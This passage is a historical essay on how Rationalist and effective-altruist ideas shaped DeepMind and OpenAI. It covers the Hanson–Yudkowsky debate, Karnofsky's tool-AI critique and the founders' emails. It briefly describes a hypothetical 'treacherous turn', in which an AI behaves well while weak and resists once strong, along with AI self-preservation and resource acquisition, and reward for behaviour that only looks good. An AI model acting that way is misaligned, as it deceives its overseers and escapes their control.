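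The research on bias can explain why people would neglect a real danger, but it cannot show that the danger is real, because people would also ignore an imaginary one. Yudkowsky acknowledges this, writing that anyone who wants to know the probability of an asteroid strike has to study astronomy and the historical record, and should avoid making the argument about the other side's psychology.

The same biases can also make people too worried. Yudkowsky once put a 90% probability on AI arriving between 2005 and 2025, most likely in 2018, but by 2006 he called that estimate "complete gibberish". His warning about long chains of events also applies to his own argument. If someone gives each of the four premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four hold is about 41%. This is a good reason to doubt anyone who is certain of catastrophe, but a 41% chance of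 everyone dying would still be an emergency.

### Would one machine leave the rest behind?

Robin Hanson had written about the future of AI for years and thought the third premise was wrong. He and Yudkowsky argued about it on Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company whose tools help it make better tools. It plans to keep its best improvements secret until it can suddenly take over most industries. An investor would want strong evidence before believing the plan would work, because real companies improve in many small steps and rely on ideas and products from outside. Hanson expected AI to develop the same way. He thought the world economy might start growing much faster, as it did after farming and industry arrived, but no single project would get far enough ahead to rule everyone else.

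Yudkowsky replied that UberTool's engineers would have the same brains however good their tools became. An AI that rewrote itself would be improving the intelligence that makes the improvements, which he said no company had ever done. He also pointed to human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to an ape's brain produced a species that took over the planet. Hanson put more weight on culture. He argued that humans pulled ahead when they became able to pass on what they learned, and that a lone machine would lose the benefit of everyone else's discoveries.

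Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about which part of the past the future would resemble, and neither could test his view. They still disagreed in 2016, after a DeepMind program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. According to *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, an entry in a wiki hostile to him, Hanson proposed a way to check his theory, and Yudkowsky answered that the world would have ended before anyone could use it. AI's development since then gives each of them some support. Several companies have kept pace with one another and have needed huge amounts of data, money and staff, as Hanson's view would suggest. But the systems learn a wide range of skills by one general method, which fits Yudkowsky's view better than Hanson's expectation of a slow accumulation of specialised parts.

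Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, accepted the danger but objected to the plan to solve Friendliness first. Commenting on Yudkowsky's essay in September 2008, he predicted that solving it would take longer than building the first powerful artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. A small group that insisted on this order would therefore finish too late to matter. He also thought that anyone who worked on safety without a particular AGI design would miss important things. Yudkowsky answered that safety can't be added to a finished machine: "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." He added that researchers who watched their rivals would never see what the problem required. Legg preferred to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible because it was likely to be the one that mattered, and if he was right,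 people who feared AI had a reason to build it themselves.

### Karnofsky's objections

In June 2010, Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI brought enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the discussion. But he doubted that the Singularity Institute was a good place to donate, and he explained why in a 2012 critique.

Karnofsky began by supposing that the institute had built a superintelligence, written what it considered an airtight argument that the machine's goals were Friendly, and had a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute switched the machine on. The argument might contain an error, the goals might be disastrous in some way nobody had foreseen, or the machine might have a faulty picture of the world. Complicated plans usually fail when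 people cannot test and adjust them. Karnofsky was therefore more pessimistic than the institute about its solution, but his argument did not undermine the four premises.

Karnofsky's other main objection was that an AGI could be a tool, which advises, rather than an agent, which acts. If so, the solution would be unnecessary. Tools and agents both use the data they have to work out which action would best achieve some aim, but an agent carries out the action, while a tool shows it to a person along with its likely consequences. Google Maps, for example, finds a good route and shows it to the driver, who can change the settings or ignore it. It has no goal that tricking the driver would serve. Karnofsky thought nearly all software worked this way. He argued that people could even use a tool AGI to solve the Friendliness problem, and would have little use for the institute's earlier work.

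Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, had read a draft of Karnofsky's critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He agreed that its complaints were either correct, especially about how the organisation had been run, or mistaken for reasons the institute had never clearly explained. He promised improvements on both counts in a comment under the post.

In response to the point about tools, Yudkowsky argued that a driver can check a route by looking at a map, but a plan to cure a disease or reform an economy could have more consequences than anyone could read. The program would have to select which ones to show, and selecting well would depend on what people care about, so building the tool would still require specifying human values. This argument is good for very ambitious plans but weaker for limited questions, where a person can test the advice before relying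 on it.

When the three men met in January 2014, they found that much of their disagreement was about how much confidence to place in predictions about the distant future. Karnofsky thought people had a poor record of making them and a good record of simply doing useful things. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser thought they knew enough about a few possible disasters to choose between them. According to MIRI, all three agreed that multiplying an enormous benefit by a tiny probability is a bad way to decide what to fund. Critics often accuse the Rationalists of this reasoning, which resembles Pascal's wager on the existence of God. Yudkowsky's own case, however, relied on his belief that catastrophe was likely.

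### Tallinn and Bostrom

Karnofsky had already tried the argument about tools on Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype. The two spoke by phone in May 2011, joined by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and then exchanged emails until late June. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published the exchange.

Tallinn credited the institute with alerting him to the danger. He did not know its research well, and he thought its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem. A comparison with human history convinced him. People had transformed the planet in about 100,000 years because they were more intelligent than other animals, and had wiped out many species without meaning to. He could not imagine the world staying much the same if people created machines as far above humans as humans are above insects. He gave AGI at least a 10% chance of arriving within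 two decades, and put the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits. He compared his attitude to that of someone with a terminal disease who looks for a cure even when the chances are poor.

When Karnofsky proposed a machine that only answers questions, Tallinn replied that it might do damage while working out the answer, for example by turning the planet into computer hardware. He added that even if it didn't, somebody could write a short program that repeatedly asked the machine for the best next action and carried out each answer. Competing teams would be tempted to do this, and to ask the machine how to improve itself. Karnofsky thought people would refuse to take such an obvious risk.

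Tallinn then counted the conditions that had to hold for Karnofsky to be right: the first AGI would have to be a tool, it would have to cause no side effects, and nobody could use it to build another kind of AGI. He put the chance below 10% just because all three had to hold, and probably below 1% once he considered the other evidence. Tallinn, a wealthy entrepreneur, was applying the lesson about long chains of events from Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter. AI companies now sell agents that write and run programs, so he was right that developers would not stop at tools. Karnofsky was also right that useful AI could come from prediction, without programmers writing down a goal for it to maximise.

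In one of his emails, Tallinn mentioned a book that Bostrom was writing, which came out in 2014 as *Superintelligence*. Bostrom gave names to two of the premises. The "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and "instrumental convergence" is the tendency of very different goals to require the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak because that serves its aims, and stops once it is strong enough to resist. If that could happen, good behaviour during testing would not prove that a system was safe, which is a problem for anyone relying on trial and error.

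LessWrong readers already knew most of this. But an Oxford professor wrote the book and a university press published it, and it set out the whole case in one place for people who would never have read hundreds of blog posts. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter that August and warned that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates recommended it the following year.

It also helped to change Karnofsky's mind. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) explains that he had first assumed AI experts had good reasons for being unconcerned and were just not sharing them. He thought the difference between tools and agents might be one of those reasons. Then he got to know the researchers better, saw how they and others received *Superintelligence*, and heard reports of a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. He concluded that the experts had no such answer,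 because no academic field was responsible for the question. Their silence had been his main reason for thinking Yudkowsky was wrong, though it was also poor evidence that Yudkowsky was right. By 2016 he was advocating funding for work on the risk, with Open Philanthropy's support.

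## What part did Rationalists play in founding DeepMind?

DeepMind's co-founders, Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, had already sold the company to Google when Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Legg had by far the closest ties of the three to Yudkowsky's circle, and most of the Rationalists' contribution to DeepMind came through him.

### Legg's path to AI risk

Legg heard Yudkowsky give a talk in 2000. Yudkowsky was then only beginning to doubt that a superintelligence would automatically be good, so the talk was probably more about the promise of such machines than their danger.

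In 2008 Legg completed a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence*. He had been working with Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who had devised AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfectly intelligent agent. AIXI considers every program that could have produced what it has observed, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could do the calculation. But Legg and Hutter used the same ideas to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and to give an agent a score:

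intelligence = the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−K) × V

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. An environment with a 10-bit description therefore counts eight times as much as one with a 13-bit description. The score measures success at whatever the environment rewards, which fits Yudkowsky's point that an intelligent machine need not be kind. But the mathematics came from academic computer science, not from the Sequences.

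The Singularity Institute's Canadian arm awarded Legg a $10,000 prize. In Despres's *Interview with Shane Legg*, Legg lists the effect of cognitive bias on financial markets and the safety of advanced AI among his interests, which sound much like those of a LessWrong reader. But he had also studied economics, and economists have long been interested in biased investors.

Legg met Hassabis at University College London, where both worked in neuroscience, and Suleyman was a friend of Hassabis's younger brother, so the founders did not need the Rationalists to introduce them.

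### What Hassabis drew on

Hassabis came to AI through games. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a biography based on long access to him, describes a chess prodigy from a poor North London family who was an expert programmer by his teens. *Book Review*, a post about the biography on the blog Millicosm, retells how Hassabis, at twelve, resigned a gruelling game at a tournament in Liechtenstein, looked around a room full of brilliant people and decided that they were wasting their minds on chess. As a teenager he joined a games studio and worked on the AI of computer-controlled characters.

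Hassabis was also thinking about the limits of existing AI in 1994, five years before Yudkowsky started his mailing list for Singularitarians. According to UX Magazine's *Inside The Infinity Machine*, he was at Cambridge reading Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book many Rationalists also love, when he concluded that formal logic alone would not be enough to build intelligence.

After university, Hassabis founded a game studio, Elixir, and recruited a classmate, the programmer David Silver. They planned a political simulation, *Republic: The Revolution*, with hundreds of characters, each with a personality, but the computers of the time could not run it. After long delays, Elixir released a reduced version that disappointed players, and the company later closed. Hassabis concluded that rules written by programmers would never produce powerful AI, and he began a doctorate in neuroscience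 to study how brains produce intelligence.

Around then Hassabis first read *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a gifted child leads a team of young strategists and saves the world. Mallaby thinks the book shaped his plans for AI. *Book review*, a LessWrong post on the biography, reproduces a passage in which Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd" but shared one of its assumptions. He thought AI would be safest if a single project got far ahead of everyone else, an outcome Bostrom calls a "singleton". Hassabis imagined elite scientists working together in a secluded place, a mixture of Ender's space station and the Manhattan Project's camp in New Mexico.

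Hanson had attacked this same assumption in his debate with Yudkowsky. The belief alone is weak evidence of where Hassabis learned it, because he could have picked it up from Legg, from fiction or from the history of the atomic bomb. Mallaby's description suggests mostly the last two.

### The Singularity Summit and the first investors

Few British investors would fund a company that wanted to build AGI, so Hassabis and Legg looked for investors in the United States. In August 2010, both spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. Legg's talk was about measuring intelligence, and Hassabis's was about using neuroscience to build AGI.

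Peter Thiel was an early funder of the Summit and one of the Singularity Institute's main donors. His foundation had given the institute more than $1 million by 2013. Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Summit, and Yudkowsky introduced Legg and Hassabis to Thiel, who invested $2.25 million. LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people, also places Hassabis's meeting with Thiel at the Summit, though its entry and the biography may rely on the same people's memories.

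Yudkowsky's help was valuable because he could introduce the founders to Peter Thiel, who was rich and already took superintelligence seriously. Others then decided that DeepMind was a good investment. In a podcast interview summarised by Shortform (2026), Mallaby credits Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, with championing the company when most investors considered AI a dead end. Thiel encouraged such bets by giving his partners a lot of freedom.

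Thiel's own reasons also seem to have been partly commercial. The LessWrong *Book review* notes that he was comfortable backing DeepMind in 2010 in part because so few others would. By late 2012 he had decided against investing more because the company had become too expensive and, in his view, too mainstream, which the reviewer finds a bizarre way to describe AGI in 2012. Someone investing mainly to prevent human extinction would hardly have stopped because the subject had become popular.

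Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, also invested, and his motives are easier to connect to the Rationalists. In a conversation with Karnofsky in May 2011, he praised the Summit as a place to discuss and spread the institute's ideas. He said that the AI developers he had talked to were not necessarily aware of the danger. He knew of between two and five research groups that cared about safety, and said the world needed many more such groups, "be they commercial or not". He also thought discoveries by neuroscientists and AGI start-ups might make the institute's work irrelevant. DeepMind, a start-up run by a neuroscientist and a former winner of the institute's prize, fitted his description well.

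Karnofsky had suggested that if the institute really understood AGI, it should be able to sell useful inventions along the way, such as better translation software. Tallinn replied that he cared about the final result and not necessarily about commercial by-products, but he called selling them an obvious tactic for a commercial AGI start-up. So by 2011 one of the institute's supporters saw nothing wrong with a company making money from work on safe AGI.

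Elon Musk also bought a small stake, and what he learned about DeepMind later helped persuade him to start a rival.

### What Legg told LessWrong in 2011

In 2011 Legg answered a standard list of questions about risk that a LessWrong member was emailing to AI researchers. He gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no war or other disaster interrupted progress. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease close behind.

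The interviewer also asked Legg how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction. He put the chance of this happening within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He thought prolonged human suffering was unlikely, because a superintelligence that wanted to get rid of people would probably do so efficiently.

Legg was less confident than Yudkowsky about a hard takeoff. He expected the people who built the first human-level system to make it far more capable before it started to improve itself. He thought its self-improvement could then be very fast, or could be impossible if extra computing power brought diminishing returns.

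Legg held to the position he had taken against Yudkowsky in 2008 on whether safety had to come first. He called it "a bit of a chicken and egg issue", because researchers did not yet agree on what intelligence was. A LessWrong reader objected that researchers could study a range of designs, check that they were safe, and only then start building. That order would make sense if researchers knew which designs were likely to work, but in 2011 they did not.

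Legg wanted much more money spent on reducing AI risk, but he thought the bigger obstacle was that few researchers took seriously the prospect of human-level AI in their lifetimes. Until they did, work on the risk would stay on the fringe. He also worried that if mainstream researchers became alarmed late, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race.

These answers are strong evidence that Legg shared the Rationalists' fear while he was building DeepMind but rejected Yudkowsky's plan for dealing with it.

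On the last day of 2011 he also predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a single system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple new problems. Eight years later, LessWrong readers knew of no single system that combined all of these. DeepMind came close in 2022 with Gato, a network that could play games, describe pictures and control a robot arm.

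### The research programme

The interviewer asked Legg what milestone would suggest that human-level AI was less than five years away. Legg said AI would be getting close when a machine could learn "a really wide range of games" from raw sensory input and transfer what it learned from one game to another. DeepMind chose Atari video games as its first big challenge. These games suited Hassabis's career and Legg's definition of intelligence, which is based on success in many different environments.

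The company used neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units that adjust as they learn. It trained them by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different moves and gradually comes to favour those that score more points. Hassabis's old classmate David Silver, by then an expert in the technique, joined to help. In December 2013 the team showed its program playing *Breakout* at the main machine-learning conference, now called NeurIPS. The program had learned from the picture on the screen, as Legg had wanted, but it had to learn each game separately, so it did not meet the part of his test about transferring knowledge.

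DeepMind later applied neural networks to the board game Go, and then to biology. Its AlphaFold system predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Scientists knew the shapes of only a few hundred thousand proteins, too few for the usual way of training a neural network, but they had billions of sequences. AlphaFold compares a protein's sequence with those of its evolutionary relatives. If two positions in the chain tend to change together, they are probably close to each other in the folded protein. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for this work.

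DeepMind took none of these methods from the Singularity Institute, which had no comparable research programme. The Millicosm *Book Review* argues that Hassabis never behaved as though the Singularity was near. The reviewer reasons that if Hassabis had expected AI to speed up its own development, he would have put more effort into programs that write code and less into quantum chemistry.

That is a good reason to doubt that Yudkowsky's theory of self-improvement guided the company's research. It is weaker evidence about what Hassabis believed, because he may have thought AGI was close and still expected it to need new scientific ideas. Nolan reports that when Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026, he told staff that AGI was close and that getting the next steps right was critical for humanity. He also said he would spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery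 company.

### The safety terms of the Google purchase

Thiel was unwilling to invest more, so Hassabis was spending half his time looking for money in California, and he hated it. Meanwhile, Musk had boasted about DeepMind to Larry Page, Google's co-founder and chief executive at the time, which helped start a contest to buy the company. Facebook outbid Google, but Hassabis turned it down after a conversation with Mark Zuckerberg, who did not seem to see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk also made an offer, but Google could be relied on to supply enough computing power.

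In January 2014, Google agreed to buy DeepMind for more than $500 million. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported that Google had also agreed to set up an ethics board to prevent abuse of the technology, an unusual condition for such a sale. The founders also obtained a promise that Google would not use DeepMind's work for military purposes. Hassabis wanted the board because he did not fully trust a large corporation with such a powerful technology, or expect one to make quick and sensible decisions about it.

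These terms are not clear evidence of Rationalist influence, since people can want outside control over a powerful technology for other reasons. Legg had worried about extinction for years, but the LessWrong *Book review* identifies Suleyman as the founder who pressed Google hardest for a board, and Suleyman had never believed in the Singularity. His interests were more practical. At DeepMind he talked to nurses and found that they really needed better pagers.

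Some LessWrong readers doubted from the start that the board would achieve much. One thought Sergey Brin, Google's other co-founder, was the only senior figure there who cared about ethics, and that the board would matter only if DeepMind joined the research division where he spent his time. The member who had interviewed Legg in 2011 asked him for another interview, but Legg replied that the company was not speaking to the media.

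The doubters were right. Hassabis invited Musk to help oversee DeepMind, and a meeting took place in 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans there and then backed OpenAI, which Hassabis regarded as a betrayal. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021. The oversight committee no longer exists, and Google now sells military technology to the government. Hassabis had sold the company to get money and computing power that he could not easily find elsewhere, so he had little to bargain with when Google wanted more control.

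## How did Rationalist ideas reach OpenAI?

OpenAI's founders started the lab in 2015 largely because they did not want Google, which by then owned DeepMind, to build AGI first. Neither Altman, who ran the start-up funder Y Combinator, nor Musk came from the Rationalist community, but both had encountered its argument about superintelligence before they began planning a lab together.

### What the founders had read

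Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* when it came out, and Altman praised it on his blog in February 2015, in one of his first public warnings about AI. A LessWrong reader commenting on *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the founders' messages, says both men also met Bostrom at least once in 2015.

The book gave Altman and Musk reasons to fear a badly made superintelligence, but it did not recommend building one. Someone who believed that nobody knew how to control such a machine might well decide not to build it. Their correspondence better explains how this fear led them to found OpenAI.

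### What they told one another

The messages became public mainly through a lawsuit Musk filed in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman and others of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. OpenAI published some of them in its defence.

On 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Legg had used much the same reasoning against Yudkowsky in 2008.

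A month later Altman proposed that five people govern the project: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for Open Philanthropy. Altman thus hoped to involve effective altruism's largest donor six months before OpenAI existed. He also wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement". Musk agreed to all of it.

The 2026 trial of Musk's suit revealed more of these early plans. In October 2015, according to Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, Altman suggested a safety board that would act as a "second key" before the laboratory released anything dangerous. In November, Musk offered to give the project time he would otherwise have spent on SpaceX and Tesla. He wrote that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence, "then action should follow belief".

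Musk wanted to call the laboratory Freemind, to contrast it with what he saw as DeepMind's plan to rule everyone with one mind. By February 2016, DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". His worry makes sense only if one project could get so far ahead that nobody else could resist it. Yudkowsky had believed this was possible, and Hanson had disputed it. But the founders wrote more often about the wrong person controlling AI than about AI that nobody controlled, which was Yudkowsky's main fear.

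Giving powerful AI to many people helps if the danger is a tyrant. Brockman offered this reasoning to a *Wired* fact-checker in March 2016, explaining that many agents of about equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check. But giving many people the means to build AI makes matters worse if the danger is that a careless builder could kill everyone.

Scott Alexander made that second argument in *Should AI Be Open?*, which he posted on his Rationalist blog, Slate Star Codex, six days after OpenAI's launch in December 2015. On 2 January 2016, Demis Hassabis, the head of OpenAI's competitor DeepMind, sent Musk a link to the post and warned that publishing AI research would not magically make it safe and might increase the danger. Copies of the message released in 2024 hid the sender's name, but an exhibit in the 2026 trial identified him as Hassabis.

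Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever replied within an hour. Using Alexander's terms, he summarised the argument that if there is a hard takeoff, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then a laboratory that publishes everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build an unsafe AI. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should share the benefits, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk answered "Yup".

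This exchange is the clearest case of a Rationalist argument reaching the founders and getting a serious answer, but it is weaker evidence that the argument changed their plans. Altman had already planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Sutskever also had a practical reason to publish in the meantime, since it helped recruit researchers. The reservation about openness mattered later, when OpenAI held back its GPT-2 language model in 2019.

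### A quarrel over control

In 2017 the founders realised that AGI would need far more computing power than donations were likely to buy. In July, Sutskever told Musk that AGI could probably be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. He thought that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment might have a real chance of producing it. The founders began to design a for-profit company, and Musk wanted to control it, at least at first. One proposed division of the shares gave him 51.2% and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11% each.

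Sutskever and Brockman had been willing to accept a great deal to keep Musk, but on 20 September they told him they had been wrong not to consider what would happen if they succeeded. They wrote that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, so they thought it foolish to set up a company in which Musk could become the dictator. They also told Altman that they did not understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, and asked whether AGI was really his main motive.

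Musk replied that he had had enough and told them to leave or continue as a nonprofit. He left the board in February 2018. Shortly before that, Brockman sent him a plan that put more weight on the danger from AI itself. Brockman wrote that OpenAI should spend more effort on controlling the technology, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He also thought OpenAI was the only laboratory on course to solve safety, at least in outline, within three years. Few Rationalists would have shared that confidence, but a LessWrong writer could have given the same warning about winning.

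Both sides used this history at the trial. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman accused Musk of wanting to pass control of OpenAI to his children after his death, while Musk presented himself as the defender of its original concern with safety. The nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Fortune, 2026).

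The emails are more useful than the verdict for judging what the founders believed. The founders wrote them years before the lawsuit, and they discussed danger and dictatorship in private, not in front of customers or regulators. But they were also trying to persuade one another. Altman needed Musk, who gave $38 million in the early years, and he knew that Musk was afraid of both AI and Google.

### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

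Effective altruists gained a formal role at OpenAI in March 2017. OpenAI had asked Open Philanthropy to fund some safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with a much larger offer of $10 million a year for three years. In return, Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. The $30 million total was 60 times what Open Philanthropy had given MIRI the year before.

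Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains the decision to fund OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had looked for organisations that were trying to build AI capable of transforming the world, employed leading researchers and were advancing the technology. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. It also thought that if such AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably influence events much more than any group that only studied the risks. By working closely with OpenAI, Karnofsky could encourage research on alignment, meaning making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. Open Philanthropy was willing to pay a lot for a "relatively small chance of very large impact".

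Karnofsky's views had changed considerably since 2012, when he doubted that the Singularity Institute was worth supporting, but he still preferred to stay close to practical work. Open Philanthropy thought it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, as it had before, and expected a partnership with a working laboratory to help it respond to whatever happened.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied heavily on its technical advisers when it judged OpenAI to be one of the two leading laboratories, so OpenAI's own researchers may have helped to recommend it.

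The disclosed ties make it hard to see the grant as an outsider's judgment of OpenAI, though they don't show that the judgment was wrong. OpenAI did become one of the most important AI companies, and Open Philanthropy also consulted other laboratories and safety groups. Ideas could also pass between the funder and the laboratory without any formal arrangement, since three of the people concerned could discuss them at home.

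Open Philanthropy had earlier disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis, at its launch, on spreading AI as widely as possible. It thought this might be dangerous if some discoveries needed to stay secret, and cited *Should AI Be Open?*, the post that Hassabis had sent to Musk. By 2017 OpenAI had said publicly that it expected to keep some technologies private for safety reasons, and Open Philanthropy knew of no clear remaining disagreement.

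Open Philanthropy's explanation does not discuss whether the money might help OpenAI build dangerous AI sooner. Open Philanthropy could have answered that OpenAI had plenty of other donors and would have gone ahead anyway. OpenAI's 2017 tax return lists about $33 million in revenue, so $10 million a year was a large contribution, but a rich founder or a company could have replaced it. This also limited how much influence Open Philanthropy could expect to gain.

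That autumn, while the founders were arguing about whether to create a for-profit company, Altman told Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk, that Karnofsky was "irked" by the idea. Karnofsky may have offered more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million, but there was no firm commitment. The founders kept the nonprofit for the time being, though Karnofsky's objection may not have been the reason, since their quarrel with Musk is enough to explain it. OpenAI created a for-profit company in March 2019, while Karnofsky was on the board.

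### The promise to stop competing

In a charter published in April 2018, OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI might become a race without enough time for safety precautions. It said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that came close to building AGI first, if that project shared its values and took safety seriously. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

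The promise is an odd one for an ordinary business, but it makes sense to people who think a careless winner could kill everyone. In a close race, a lab that spends an extra six months testing its system may only let a rival that skipped the tests win. Each lab is then tempted to hurry, even if both would prefer to be careful. If the one behind joins the leader, the leader can slow down without losing the race.

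By this reasoning, a single careful project near the end is safer than several evenly matched ones. That is much closer to Bostrom's reasoning than to the founders' first idea of spreading AI among many people. It also fits Brockman's plan from that January, in which he said OpenAI was "not willing to destroy the world" in a last-minute race. This doesn't prove that a Rationalist wrote the clause. Altman sent Musk a draft for comment, and Musk replied that it sounded fine.

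OpenAI kept the power to decide whether a rival deserved its help. It would have to judge the rival's values, attention to safety and chance of success, and it could always decide that the rival fell short on one of them. OpenAI's president thought it was the only company likely to solve safety, so it would not easily find a rival that qualified.

When OpenAI created its for-profit arm, it told investors that it might still merge with another organisation, in which case they might receive less money or none. It also capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in and left the nonprofit's board in charge. Only a minority of directors could own a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. These rules gave directors who had no money at stake the power to overrule or remove the people running the business.

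### The safety staff

OpenAI's researchers probably brought more Rationalist ideas into its daily work than its donors did. Amodei had been on Karnofsky's call with Tallinn in 2011, and Christiano had written about AI safety for LessWrong readers. At OpenAI, both worked on alignment using existing systems rather than trying to prove a future design safe, as Yudkowsky had hoped to do.

In 2017 Christiano and Amodei, with Legg and others at DeepMind, published a method of training AI from human judgments. People choose the better of two examples of a system's behaviour. A second program learns to predict their choices, and the system is trained to behave in ways that this program scores highly. This avoids having to write down everything people want, the difficulty Yudkowsky had illustrated with his wish-granting machine. The method can still go wrong if people reward behaviour that only looks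 good.

The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, later helped to make ChatGPT pleasant to use. In the "Gods and Demons" chapter of *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao writes that much of what made OpenAI commercially successful began as safety projects. Her examples include human feedback, programs that write code, and research on how AI improves as it gets larger. Some of the staff behind this work felt that Altman was using it for the opposite of what they had intended.

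Hao describes many members of what OpenAI's staff called the "Safety clan" as early followers of effective altruism. Online forums encouraged people worried about AI to take jobs at the leading laboratories, especially those that seemed to need watching. Funding for safety research linked to effective altruism also helped. By Hao's account, it passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. People learned to ask one another for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to AI causing a catastrophe.

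Hao severely criticizes this scene, which she calls cultlike, and she separates Rationalists from effective altruists less carefully than their own members would. But she explains why their influence continued after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been effective altruism's most famous donor. After his fraud came to light, many people stopped calling themselves effective altruists but kept their friends, vocabulary and views about AI.

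OpenAI's leaders did not always do what the staff wanted. In January 2018, when OpenAI was considering selling a cryptocurrency to raise money, Altman told Musk that members of the safety team had many concerns and that he wanted everyone's views. The founders dropped the idea, but Musk had also rejected it because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility.

In 2017, Page Hedley, a policy and ethics adviser, presented ways to avoid an international arms race over AI, including a body through which countries would cooperate on safety. According to an April 2026 investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in *The New Yorker*, Brockman instead suggested that OpenAI could make money by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps in a bidding war. Staff called this the "countries plan".

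Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* quotes Hedley's exasperated summary of the idea, "what if we sold it to Putin?" Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, compared the plan to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by acting selfishly but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. OpenAI did not carry out the plan and, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, called this description of the discussions "ridiculous".

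If Hedley's account is right, Brockman worried about everyone dying in a race but also considered profiting from one. These ideas are hard to reconcile, but he raised them at different times, and people often suggest plans in meetings that they wouldn't carry out. Hedley's proposal is weak evidence of specifically Rationalist influence, because diplomats had been trying to prevent arms races long before LessWrong existed.

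By the end of 2020 the disagreements had become personal. Hao writes that Amodei and the colleagues who left with him to found Anthropic took the risk of AI devastating civilisation more seriously than Altman did. Amodei also thought that Altman had hidden parts of a deal with Microsoft and told people what they wanted to hear. He saw this as a moral failing that could endanger humanity, though at most companies it would have led only to ordinary complaints about a boss.

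### Why the board fired Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" and giving no examples. Staff revolted, Microsoft and other backers applied pressure, and Altman was chief executive again within days, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* recounts.

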